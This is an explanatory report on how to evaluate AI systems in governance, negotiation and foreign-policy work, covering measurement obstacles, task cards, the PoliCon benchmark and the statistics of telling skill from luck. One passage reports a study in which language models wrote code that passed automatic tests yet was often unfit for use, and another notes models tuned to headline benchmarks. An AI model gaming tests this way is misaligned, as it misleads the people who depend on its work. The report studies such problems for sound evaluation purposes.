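# Evaluating AI performance in governance and coordination tasks

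## The tasks, and why their results are hard to measure

Governance and coordination tasks involve deciding on behalf of a group, or bringing people with different interests to act together, as ministers, civil servants, diplomats, mediators and managers do in their jobs. Evaluating an AI system on these tasks means finding out how well it does them and whether anyone should rely on the result. Nearly all the systems now in question are language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write language. Pozniak and Sania (2026), at Harvard's Belfer Center, report in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that AI has entered foreign policy workflows before public researchers have built the means to test it there.

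The work comes in six kinds, all of which have a homely version:

- deciding policy or strategy, as when a town council sets parking charges;
- advising, as when an official writes a minister a memo on whether to lower a speed limit;
- negotiating, as when a union and an employer settle next year's pay;
- mediating, as when a neutral third person helps a divorcing couple divide the house and the savings;
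- running an organisation, as when a head teacher hires staff and shares out a budget;
- managing a shared resource, as when a farmers' association allots irrigation water in a dry summer.

Pay settlements have no equivalent of the test suites that programmers use to check their code. A test suite for a sorting function, for example, is a set of small programs that give the function known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. It returns a pass or fail in seconds, and the programmer can run it a thousand times a day.

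*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing by Relins and Birks (2026), argues that how hard an AI system's output is to evaluate depends on where the standard of correctness comes from. The maker of an image classifier sets that standard when defining the task, so the system either names the right category or doesn't. A written analysis has no such standard. Every fact in a memo can be true while the memo as a whole misleads, because the writer left something out or overemphasized something else. Code can also be harder to evaluate than it looks. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which language models wrote programs that passed their automatic tests but were often unfit for use.

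The rest of this report uses five terms, which the speed-limit memo can illustrate. The *output* is what the worker produces, here the memo. The *outcome* is what happens in the world as a result, here the number of road deaths in the following years. *Ground truth* is an agreed correct answer that evaluators can score a response against. The memo has none, unlike the sorting function. A *proxy* is something measurable that evaluators use in place of the outcome they care about, such as the marks that experienced traffic engineers give the memo. The *baseline* is the performance they compare the AI against, usually that of people doing the same task, here the marks that the same engineers give to memos by human officials.

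*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. If the engineers' marks depended more on fluent prose than on sound advice, the test would have poor construct validity even if the engineers agreed perfectly. Relins and Birks identify construct validity as the difficulty in evaluating open-ended outputs. Whether an analysis is fit for use depends on its facts, completeness, framing and relevance to the decision, and the weight of each changes with the task and the reader.

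### What gets in the way

We can observe only one outcome of a historical decision. In October 1962, President Kennedy responded to the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade, although some of his advisers wanted an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Judging how good his decision was would require knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had he decided differently, which nobody observed. The good outcome also doesn't show how risky the blockade was. A blockade with a one-in-three chance of starting a war would probably have ended the same way as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

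Results also come late. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, separates intermediate outcomes, which are nearer and easier to see, from ultimate outcomes, which can take years to appear. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, points out that a very good inner-city high school may send few pupils to Princeton and many into solid jobs, but employers make those hires a year or two after graduation and no routine reporting system records them. The delay is a bigger problem when evaluating AI than when evaluating people. A head teacher can still be judged on results that take five years to appear, but developers keep updating their models, as Pozniak and Sania note when they argue against relying on one-time results, so an evaluation that waited five years would describe a system that nobody runs any more.

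Results also depend on people outside the organisation. Wilson argues that the police should not automatically be blamed when murders or robberies rise in a city, or credited when they fall, because policing only partly affects the level of public order. In a hospital, the share of patients who recover from a given disease may depend more on how they look after themselves than on what the doctors do. Scholars of public administration call work that needs the effort of outsiders *co-production*, and Tavich describes how it makes the causes of a result hard to separate. Negotiation and mediation consist entirely of co-production. A mediator can do everything right and fail because one party's government fell that week. Averaging over many cases would remove some of the effect of luck, but each country signs few peace treaties.

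Aims also conflict, as an attempt to test a model on a live political question shows. Britain's Infected Blood Compensation Scheme exists to pay people whom the health service infected through contaminated blood. In *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, Turobov (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, the context, the proposed scheme and the criticism of it, and asked it to judge the matter as a member of a high-level political committee. The model recommended not adopting the regulations and immediately sending them back with demands for timelines, adjudication criteria and a budget allocation. Turobov judged this answer to be outside sensible political decision-making.

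He may well be right, since sending the regulations back would have made people who had already waited for decades wait longer. But a careful finance official might have produced much the same list. Turobov reports a single answer from one model, now an old one, with no politician's answer for comparison. We can therefore learn little from the episode about what language models can do, and more about how such answers are graded. The grade depends on how much weight the grader gives to speed and justice for the victims relative to administrative order, and there is no fact to look up that would settle the right weighting.

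Negotiation results are hard to measure because opponents hide what they want. Suppose a buyer pays £290,000 for a house that the seller would have sold for £270,000. The seller has good reason to keep that limit secret, and without it an outsider who read the whole correspondence still couldn't tell whether the buyer bargained well. In a classroom exercise, the organiser can set the seller's limit in advance and score the deal against it, but this isn't possible in a real sale. Pozniak and Sania observe that governments also misrepresent both their actions and their preferences, which obscures the ground truth an evaluator would need. Records of real diplomacy would make the best test material, but they are also the records that states least want to release.

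Evaluators create the last obstacle themselves, because once a measure becomes a target, people start to work towards the measure itself. Foreign aid has a long record of this. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buch, Buntaine and Parks, 2015) asks why decades of money and effort from aid agencies have mostly failed to build better public institutions in developing countries. Part of its answer is that donors require observable indicators of success, which gives governments that depend on aid a strong incentive to signal performance by hitting those indicators. Dan Honig, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, draws on a database of 14,000 projects and eight case studies to argue that tight controls push projects towards whatever staff can measure and report. He adds that aid workers, from field staff to senior managers, broadly know this already, so pointing out the problem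 does not fix it.

Measurement should still continue. Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018) finds two ways that field offices can go wrong when managers cannot easily watch them. Field workers who are left alone can use the slack for their own ends, while close control takes away their freedom to respond to the situation they face. AI developers face similar pressure. Turobov argues that companies tune their models to the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that make headlines, and that the scores then improve whether or not they matter for political work.

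### Wilson's four types of agency

These obstacles affect some tasks more than others. In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson (1989) showed where they arise by sorting public agencies into four types, according to whether an observer can see their outputs (what the staff do and produce) and whether an observer can see their outcomes. The book covers the foreign service, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Postal Service and the public schools, among others. Tavich applied the scheme to a single organisation, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, and found all four types within it.

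| Type | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Tavich's example | Tasks that fall nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people | Sharing out a resource that someone can meter |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice | Advising; deciding policy or strategy |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people towards work and independence | Running a firm; mediating, if a signed settlement is the goal |
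| Coping | No | No | Care and protection services (social work) | Negotiating behind closed doors; mediating, if lasting peace is the goal |

Only policy advice appears in Tavich's own chart. The other entries in the last column come from asking the same two questions, and several could be classified differently. Irrigation looks like production if the question is how much water each user got this month, but much less so if the question is whether the aquifer will last. The type assigned to mediation depends on how success is defined. Tavich had the same difficulty at the ministry, where fraud prevention, one part of paying out income support, takes more discretion than the rest and does not fit well under production. Wilson himself warned readers to use the typology with caution.

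Van de Walle (2014), in *Building Resilience in Public Organizations*, recalls Wilson's point that very few government organisations are of the production type, yet reformers tend to treat them all as if they were, with tight procedures and detailed records. A leaderboard that ranks AI diplomats by a single score would repeat this mistake.

Using a language model for the job makes the outputs easier to observe. A human mediator's private conversations usually leave no transcript, whereas the people who deploy a model can keep every message it sends. In principle, this moves craft work towards production and coping work towards procedural. The outcomes are still as hard to observe as before, and, as Relins and Birks would insist, having the output is not enough to know whether it is any good.

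Outputs can also mislead when they are chosen only because they are available to count. Wilson noticed that proxies for police performance are nearly always measures of process, such as response times, arrest rates and clearance rates, which may have no relation to crime or public order. He suggested picking a neighbourhood with a definite problem, such as a bar with frequent brawls, acting on it, and comparing conditions before and after by tracking calls for help, surveying residents by telephone, or paying someone local to count what happens on the street. He thought such measures were among the few valid ones available to the police, though he accepted that a neighbourhood can get measurably better while the city's crime rate gets worse.

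### The case of foreign policy

Foreign policy involves nearly all of these obstacles. Pozniak and Sania group its difficulties into representation, inference and specification.

Representation is the problem of describing a situation in a form that a test can use. The board game Diplomacy, in which players bargain and move armies across a map of Europe, has a fixed board and a fixed list of legal moves, whereas a real foreign ministry can invent a new legal instrument, link the dispute to an unrelated one, or negotiate away the institution that enforces the rules. Pozniak and Sania conclude that a multiple-choice question or a one-shot scenario can mislead as a test of diplomatic judgement as a whole, though it may be adequate for testing a small, clearly defined part of the job.

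Inference here means working out the true state of affairs from noisy information. (AI engineers also use the word to mean running a trained model.) The problems of inference include hidden preferences and missing counterfactuals, which cause difficulty for both diplomats and evaluators.

Specification is the problem of stating what would count as success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, and it answers to a legislature that has to ratify the deal and to ministries that disagree. Defining success is therefore "partly a political act", as Pozniak and Sania put it. They want evaluations to reward a system that lays out the trade-offs and keeps the uncertainty visible. That seems right for an adviser but less so for a negotiator, who eventually has to accept the offer or walk away. Pozniak and Sania in effect concede this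 by proposing to test small tasks inside a ministry's workflow and leave the contested judgements to people.

To find out how much testing of this sort has been done, Pozniak and Sania merged three overlapping collections of records, drawn from AI conferences, work on AI governance and safety, and writing on topics bordering on statecraft. The merged set held 79,954 records dated from January 2018 to 22 April 2026, nearly all with a title and an abstract. They then searched it for keywords related to AI, to evaluation or governance methods, and to statecraft and related fields. As a check, they tried the search on 17 relevant papers they already knew, and it found all of them.

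The researchers built a queue of 1,370 records from the results, made up of 870 candidates and a sample of 500 that the search had rejected. GPT-5.5 labelled each one from its title and abstract and accepted 413 as covering both a relevant domain and a relevant method. Most of those were on neighbouring subjects, with 310 on cyber and information operations and 85 on negotiation in general. Fourteen were about statecraft or a game that stands in for it. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 12, about 0.015 per cent of all the records searched.

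Five of the 12 address real statecraft. They cover the safety of AI in military decision support, the behaviour of models and human experts in wargames, the risk that models escalate a crisis, bias over territorial disputes, and the balance of interests and ethics in international events. Some of these, such as the wargame and escalation papers, rely on simulations. The other seven use games, six of them Diplomacy and one Civilization.

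The low percentage is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, since most papers at AI conferences are not about any particular use of AI. The comparison of 12 with 413 is more informative. The screen could also have missed relevant papers because it did not cover full texts. It would have missed, for example, a paper with a general title that tests diplomatic advice in its fourth section. None of the 500 rejected records checked was a missed statecraft paper, but that does not rule out a large number of misses. If as many as 0.6 per cent of the roughly 79,000 records outside the candidate list were relevant (more than 450 papers), a random sample of 500 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

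The paper's bibliography suggests that the count of twelve is a minimum. Pozniak and Sania cite two benchmarks that are not among the twelve, one by Jensen and colleagues on critical foreign-policy decisions and one by Liang and colleagues built around the United Nations. They also acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may run classified evaluations that no search of public literature could find. A foreign ministry that had tested a model thoroughly on its own past negotiations would have good reasons to keep the test secret, and so would the company that sold it the model.

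## Defining the role and what counts as success

Before a ministry tests a model, it has to define the job the model would do. "Diplomat" is too broad. *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a newsletter article from fp21, describes a report suggesting that AI may soon be capable of most of a diplomat's job, including negotiation, crisis response, translation and visa applications. No single test could confirm or refute that claim, because a model could be excellent at translation and still be useless in a crisis.

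Questions that sound alike can also need different tests. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, a call for ways to evaluate AI for foreign policy and national security users, suggests that officials might ask a model whether the Iranian regime will survive another two years of pressure, or what to prioritise in a Ukraine peace deal. Anyone can check the answer about Iran in two years, but there is no date by which events will settle what the peace deal should have prioritised.

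The first step of an evaluation is therefore to replace the question "is it good at diplomacy?" with a list of bounded tasks, each with an input, an output, a human role and a scoring rule. Pozniak and Sania call this working from the demand side, because the list starts from work that a ministry needs done. Much of the work in the 413 papers that passed their screen instead starts from a model and a suspected weakness, then picks tasks that expose that weakness.

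Suppose a river starts in one country and flows into another, whose farms and capital city depend on it. The upstream country is building a dam, and the downstream country's foreign ministry has to negotiate a treaty on how much water the dam will release in dry months. The ministry has negotiated such a treaty once in forty years, and it asks whether an AI could negotiate this one.

### Five stages of the work

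Pozniak and Sania divide foreign-policy work into five stages and give one sample task for each.

- *Research.* The model maps the actors, what each wants and what limits each. For the river, a good map would include the dam's lenders and the downstream farmers' unions as well as the two governments. Evaluators score how complete the map is, whether every claim has a traceable source, whether the model marks what is uncertain, and whether it catches omissions.
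- *Analyse.* The model looks for signs that the dispute is escalating and writes a risk assessment with links to the evidence. Evaluators score its false alarms, its calibration (whether events it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time), whether it keeps the caveats in its sources, and how well it resists material that an adversary has planted to mislead it.
- *Strategize.* The model writes a menu of policy options. Evaluators score whether the menu shows the trade-offs, stays within the law and includes options that would not inflame the dispute. A red team, meaning people whose job is to attack the plan, supplies objections.
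- *Execute.* The model reviews draft treaty language and flags clauses, caveats and obligations. Evaluators score the accuracy of its citations, its handling of ambiguous wording, its record of who owes what, and whether it calls for human review when it should.
- *Monitor.* After the signing, the model tracks whether both sides comply. Evaluators score its sourcing, its consistency over months or years, what it does when sources conflict, and whether it passes doubtful cases to a person.

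The five sample tasks are easier to score than whether a system "solved" a foreign-policy problem, but none of them is negotiating. The closest is reviewing a draft, which an official can do alone. Pozniak and Sania offer the list as an illustration, so the omission is not a serious flaw, but the ministry would have to write its own tasks for the work it cares about most.

### Two task cards

Pozniak and Sania call the written specification of a task a *task card*. A card for detecting escalation, for example, would set out the scenario, the signals in it, the distortions that obscure them, and when the system should be uncertain. They also want responsibility to return to an accountable person at each point in the work. The scoring rule has to separate what evaluators can score directly, what experts must judge, and what the test cannot resolve.

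Here are two cards that the river ministry might write.

| | Card 1: who wants what | Card 2: rules for dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Research | Strategize |
| Input | 200 public documents, including speeches, dam contracts and river-flow records | The checked map from card 1, 20 years of monthly flow records, and the ministry's legal limits |
| Output | A map of the actors, with their interests, their constraints and a source for each claim | Four to six ways of sharing the water in dry years, with the costs and risks of each |
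| Human role | A desk officer corrects the map and signs it off | The chief negotiator chooses, amends or rejects; the model makes no recommendation |
| Evaluators score directly | The share of claims that their sources support; how many of ten actors, listed beforehand by the ministry, appear on the map | Whether the promised water ever exceeds the recorded flow; whether any option breaks a legal limit |
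| Experts judge | Whether the omissions would mislead a negotiator | Whether the options really differ and the stated trade-offs are fair |
| Stays unresolved | The worst deal that the upstream government would accept | Whether the upstream government would have signed; whether farms or fisheries deserve the water more |
| Baseline | Two desk officers with the same documents and two days | Officials working without the model |

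People already do what Card 1 describes. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), some negotiators were already using ChatGPT to summarise their cases. One expected AI to take over parts of context analysis, which includes working out each side's position, interests and needs.

The ban on recommendations in card 2 comes from a related project, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, in which Ma and Mei (2024) designed tools with 32 experienced frontline negotiators. Tools that helped the negotiators put a case in context and explore options and their risks were more effective than tools that recommended a strategy. The negotiators also tolerated occasional biases and hallucinations (facts that the model had made up), which surprised the researchers. This tolerance may have been reasonable, since the negotiators were used to checking information with their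 peers. But the ministry shouldn't score card 1 by its negotiators' satisfaction, because a satisfied user might not have noticed an invented source.

Evaluators can score how the model handles the unresolved row, where the upstream government's limit is unknown. If the model states that limit as a fact, it should lose marks for failing to flag uncertainty. Evaluators can't score the model against expert estimates of the missing answer. A panel of retired ambassadors could rate each option from 1 to 10 for the chance that the upstream government would have signed it, but nobody could check the ratings.

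For baselines, Pozniak and Sania suggest comparing, where possible, people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, partly to find out whether officials come to rely on the model too much. They also suggest restricting access to sensitive tests. Card 2, for example, contains the ministry's legal limits, which the upstream delegation would want to know.

### Who has to be satisfied

Card 2 leaves open whether farms or fisheries deserve the water more, but a treaty has to divide it somehow. Someone must decide whose satisfaction counts, and the same model can look good or bad depending on that decision.

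In *PoliCon*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that lets the evaluator adjust that decision. They collected 30,698 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022 and kept 2,225 after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. For each task, they choose one issue, such as a collapse in dairy prices, and the two, four or six parties whose votes on it differed most. They then set a political goal and give each party a random share of the seats, which makes it harder for a model to do well by favouring the parties that are large in real life. The model under test reads a short background, each party's stance and the goal, then writes a one-paragraph resolution.

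A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then stands in for the voters. It gives each party's reaction to the draft a score from 0 to 9, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the share of that party's members voting in favour, so that 5 means about half. If party *i* has the score uᵢ and the share of seats wᵢ, the support in the whole chamber is

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The benchmark has five goals:

- simple majority, where the draft passes if u is at least 5;
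- two-thirds majority, where it passes if u is at least 6.67;
- veto, where u must be at least 5 and one named party's own score must be at least 6;
- the Rawlsian goal, after the philosopher John Rawls, where the result is the lowest score that any party gives;
- the utilitarian goal, where the result is the sum of the parties' scores, which the published tables give on the same 0 to 9 scale.

The last two do not depend on seats and have no pass mark. In the dairy example, parties with 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent of the seats support the draft at rates of 50, 90, 70 and 30 per cent, which comes to 60 per cent of the chamber. The draft fails because the task required two-thirds, though it would have passed by simple majority.

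The river treaty can illustrate a sharper conflict. Suppose the downstream parliament has to ratify it and has three parties, representing farmers, city residents and fishing villages. Draft A allocates nearly all the dry-season water to irrigation and the capital, and the estuary where the villagers fish runs dry in August. Draft B keeps some water for the estuary.

| | Farmers (55% of seats) | City (35%) | Fishing (10%) | Support in the chamber | Sum | Lowest score |
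|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 7 | 1 | 7.50 | 17 | 1 |
| Draft B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.55 | 16 | 5 |

Draft A passes by a simple majority and by two-thirds, but it fails if even the least satisfied party must give it a score of at least 5. Draft B meets that requirement but fails a two-thirds vote. An evaluator who reports that a model wrote a successful treaty has already chosen one of the last three columns as the standard for success. Ministers should make that choice, and the evaluator should have them write it on the card before anyone sees the drafts.

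Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute scores describe older systems. They also tried two mechanical rules, one that submits a randomly chosen party's stance as the resolution and one that submits the largest party's stance. These are the results for three of the models and the largest-party rule in tasks with four parties.

| Goal | Largest-party rule | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
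|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (passed) | 74% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Two-thirds majority (passed) | 37% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Veto (passed) | 44% | 55% | 62% | 66% |
| Rawlsian (0–9) | 2.02 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Utilitarian (0–9) | 4.79 | 6.27 | 6.62 | 6.56 |

Some of the drop from the first row to the second is arithmetic, since any draft that clears two-thirds also clears a half. The largest-party rule involves no compromise, yet it wins a simple majority about three times in four. With only two parties, it passes 80 per cent of the time and beats three of the six models. On the Rawlsian goal, it does no better than choosing a party at random, which scores 2.01. A ministry that scored drafts by simple majority alone could easily mistake siding with the strongest party for skill at finding agreement.

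Changing the goal can also change which model comes first. With six parties, GPT-4o passes 63 per cent of the two-thirds tasks and Gemini passes 58 per cent, but Gemini scores slightly higher on the Rawlsian goal, at 3.51 against 3.42. I wouldn't choose a model on gaps that small. The policy area makes a bigger difference. With four parties and a two-thirds goal, GPT-4o passes 74 per cent of the tasks on fisheries and 49 per cent of those on foreign and security policy.

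The reliability of these numbers depends on the simulated votes. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated scores with real votes in about 41,800 cases and found a correlation of 0.83, but some of that correlation must come from the voting model recovering results already in the text it read. That text consisted of summaries of the parties' stances, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, which was given the debates and each party's real vote score. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to match its wording to the score, using phrases like "strongly supports" for a high score and "rejects" for a low one.

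The voting model isn't told to vote either, only to rate how well the draft captures the party's stance and how feasible the draft is. The benchmark averages the two ratings, so a party that hated a very practical draft might count as lukewarm. As a further check, 20 people rated 100 drafts written by models, and the simulated scores differed from theirs by 1.61 points on average. This is better evidence because the drafts were new, but the raters used the same two criteria, and nobody knows how members of the European Parliament would have voted on these drafts.

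### What a list of tasks leaves out

An obvious objection to task cards is that a negotiator's skill lies largely in what happens between the tasks. Pozniak and Sania themselves say that the order of concessions, the handling of deadlock and the gradual building of trust often matter as much as the final agreement. If the downstream delegation offers to share its flow data in the first week, the offer may build goodwill, but the same offer may look desperate in the last week, after talks have stalled. Neither of the ministry's cards would capture this difference.

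Labour economists have already argued over whether a list of tasks can adequately describe a job. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many of the tasks in each American occupation a language model could help people do in half the time. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object that a list of tasks misses "the connective tissue between items", along with tacit knowledge, trust and relationships. Eloundou and colleagues had conceded that their analysis would largely fail if tasks described most work poorly.

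Lund and colleagues also point to a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the same scoring instructions. The models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and they disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. This may be early support for Lund and colleagues' view, as they claim, but vague job descriptions could produce the same disagreement.

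The objection also has a mathematical version. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad part can ruin the whole, as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose one model scores 0.82 on each of the five stages, for a product of 0.37. Another scores 0.95 on four stages and 0.3 on the fifth, which gives the same average but a product of only 0.24. Averaging the task cards would hide this difference. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters, rather than average exposure. Their argument is theoretical, and a weak stage may do less damage in diplomacy, since a good negotiator can sometimes make up for a poor briefing.

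If we tested the whole role at once, nobody could interpret the score. If the AI ran the river talks and the upstream government signed, the dam's lenders might have forced the government to sign. If the talks failed, the ministry couldn't tell whether the AI had overlooked the lenders or made its best offer too late, so it wouldn't know what to fix. Whole-role scores also can't be combined across cases. Pozniak and Sania note that a system judged on economic results in trade talks cannot be meaningfully compared with one judged on how long a ceasefire lasts, and they reject leaderboards that rank models on diplomacy as a whole.

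Some evidence from the British civil service suggests that a single figure for a role can hide large differences between its tasks. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts and had eight models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. Differences between tasks within the same role made up 65.3 per cent of the variation in these estimates, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0 per cent. Nobody tested an AI on the tasks themselves. Because models disagree so much when they make such estimates, the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

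I think this reply rules out the single score, but it doesn't make the list of tasks complete. Pozniak and Sania would have people fit the parts back together, which suits a model that advises a human negotiator. The river ministry asked about a model that negotiates, so it would need more cards to test how the model connects the tasks. For one card, the model could do the research and then write the options, with a false claim planted in the map of actors, and evaluators would count how often the mistake reaches the options. For another, evaluators could give the model the record of a past negotiation up to its sixth week, ask whether to make an offer now or wait, and have experienced negotiators judge the answer. Trust is harder to test with a card because it depends on what the upstream delegation has come to expect over months of dealing with the same counterpart. Evaluators could only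 learn that from the delegation, or from people who play its part for long enough to form their own expectations.

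## How many outcomes it takes to tell skill from luck

Luck affects treaties so much that a ministry would need a far longer record than any has to tell, from how long treaties last, whether an AI negotiates them better than people do. Real results are the most direct evidence an evaluator can have, and with a long enough record the river ministry could use them instead of its task cards, without arguments about graders or scoring rules.

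### The calculation for treaties

Suppose half of the water treaties negotiated by people are still in force after ten years, and an AI would raise this to 60 per cent. Evaluators want to know how many negotiations people and the AI must each complete before the difference shows up reliably. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power).

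1. A treaty either lasts or doesn't. If the true success rate is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). That is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for people and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the AI.
2. Over n negotiations, the variance of a group's observed success rate is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent groups add up, so the gap between their observed rates has a variance of 0.49/n. Its standard error, which measures how far luck typically pushes the gap from its true value, is the square root of that, or 0.7/√n.
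3. For 5 per cent significance, evaluators declare a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good groups would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, 5 per cent of the time.
4. For 80 per cent power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because luck pulls the observed gap down by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20 per cent of the time. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
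5. The true gap is 0.10, so 0.10 = 2.80 × 0.7/√n. This gives √n = 19.6 and n = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 negotiations in each group.

The same steps give a general formula for any two success rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The river ministry's record consists of one treaty. If each group completed ten negotiations a year, the trial would take 38.5 years, plus another ten to see whether the last treaties held.

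The gap is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of negotiations.

| Success rate of people | Success rate of the AI | Negotiations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 90% | 17 |

Evaluators can therefore detect a very large improvement from a short record, although the formula is only rough for samples as small as the one in the last row. A ministry would more plausibly get a moderate improvement, such as the rise from 50 to 60 per cent, which evaluators would detect only about 7 per cent of the time with ten negotiations in each group.

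Short records can also make luck look like skill. A negotiator with a true success rate of 50 per cent will succeed in at least eight out of ten negotiations about 5 per cent of the time. Among five such negotiators, the chance that at least one does this well is about one in four. A ministry that tests five models and picks the one with the best record runs the same risk of mistaking luck for skill.

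### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Some failures, such as a negotiator misreading a threat and starting a border war, are so serious that even a low rate matters. An evaluation with no such failures is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Suppose an AI completes n independent negotiations without a disaster. If its true disaster rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

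(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a disaster, the upper bound is about 3 per cent. An AI that caused a disaster in 3 per cent of negotiations would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 without a disaster.

The Cuban blockade was a single trial. By this standard, eight blockades in a row that ended peacefully would rule out a one-in-three risk of war, but ruling out a one-in-a-thousand risk would take about 3,000. If one trial ended in war, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the evaluators would need roughly 4,700 trials to rule out a one-in-a-thousand risk.

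### Copies of a model are not independent trials

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that once we know the success rate, one result doesn't help us predict the next. This assumption is very easy to violate with an AI. The ministry could run 100 copies of a model on the river dispute overnight and get 100 results. But the copies are identical except for some randomness in how they choose their words, so if one misunderstands a drought clause, the others probably will too. The ministry would learn a lot about how the model handles this dispute but very little about how it handles disputes in general.

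Running the model ten times on each of ten disputes would help only a little. If every run of a dispute ended the same way, the ministry would have ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the disaster rate would be 26 per cent instead of 3.

Results from different cases can also be correlated. Treaties on the same river system depend on the same rainfall, and treaties signed in the same year depend on the same world economy. Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With clusters of ten and a modest correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, which raises the required number of negotiations in each group from 385 to 1,078.

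Shared weaknesses also make the AI riskier to deploy. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool them all, whereas an opponent who learns to fool one of a ministry's twenty human negotiators has to start again with the next.

### Whether national leaders affect growth

Economists have faced the same problem with human leaders. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, whereas the economy often causes other changes of leader, as when voters remove a government during a recession. Jones and Olken excluded assassinations because they may reflect conditions in the country. Among all the leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with usable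 growth data.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth also changes between five-year periods under the same leader, so they checked whether the changes around deaths were unusually large. The variance of these changes was 1.312 times its normal level.

That ratio can be used to estimate θ, the effect on growth of one standard deviation in leader quality. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, so luck gives a five-year average a variance of 6.0²/5. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two leaders, the leader adds θ² to that variance, and the ratio becomes 1 + 5θ²/6.0². Setting this equal to 1.312 gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is a large effect, since an extra 1.5 points of growth a year makes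 a country about 16 per cent richer after a decade.

The evidence that leaders affect economic growth is fairly good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would occur about 6 per cent of the time on one of Jones and Olken's tests and 2 per cent on the other. When they also left out the two years after the year of death, in case the change of power itself disrupted the economy, the figures rose to 7 and 17 per cent. The estimated effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, and they detected none for the 22 leaders of democracies. They found no unusual change in wars after a leader's death, but warned that wars may be too rare for their sample to show one.

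Working out which leaders were good is harder still. For average growth over five years, the standard deviation from luck alone is about 2.7 percentage points, nearly twice the estimated effect of leader quality. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of 650 individual leaders and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. In its simulations, a leader's average growth rate in office was a worse estimate of the leader's contribution than assuming a contribution of zero. The paper's preferred method divides the gap between that average and the typical leader's by six. The ministry should be similarly cautious about an AI's first few results.

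### How much of the CEO effect is chance

There are far more chief executives than heads of government, but researchers still disagree about how much chief executives matter. They usually start with the profits of many firms over many years, measured as a percentage of each firm's assets. They estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry and the firm, then attribute to the CEO any further variation associated with changes of CEO. Estimates of this "CEO effect" are often around 15 per cent of the variation in profits.

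In 2014 Markus Fitza tested how much of the apparent effect of CEOs on company profits could be chance. Using data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, he attributed 17.7 per cent of the variation in profits to CEOs (Carrier Management, 2015). He then replaced every profit figure with a random number and ran the analysis again. Although CEOs could not have influenced these numbers, the method still attributed 13.3 per cent of the variation to them. Fitza concluded that only about 4 to 5 per cent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

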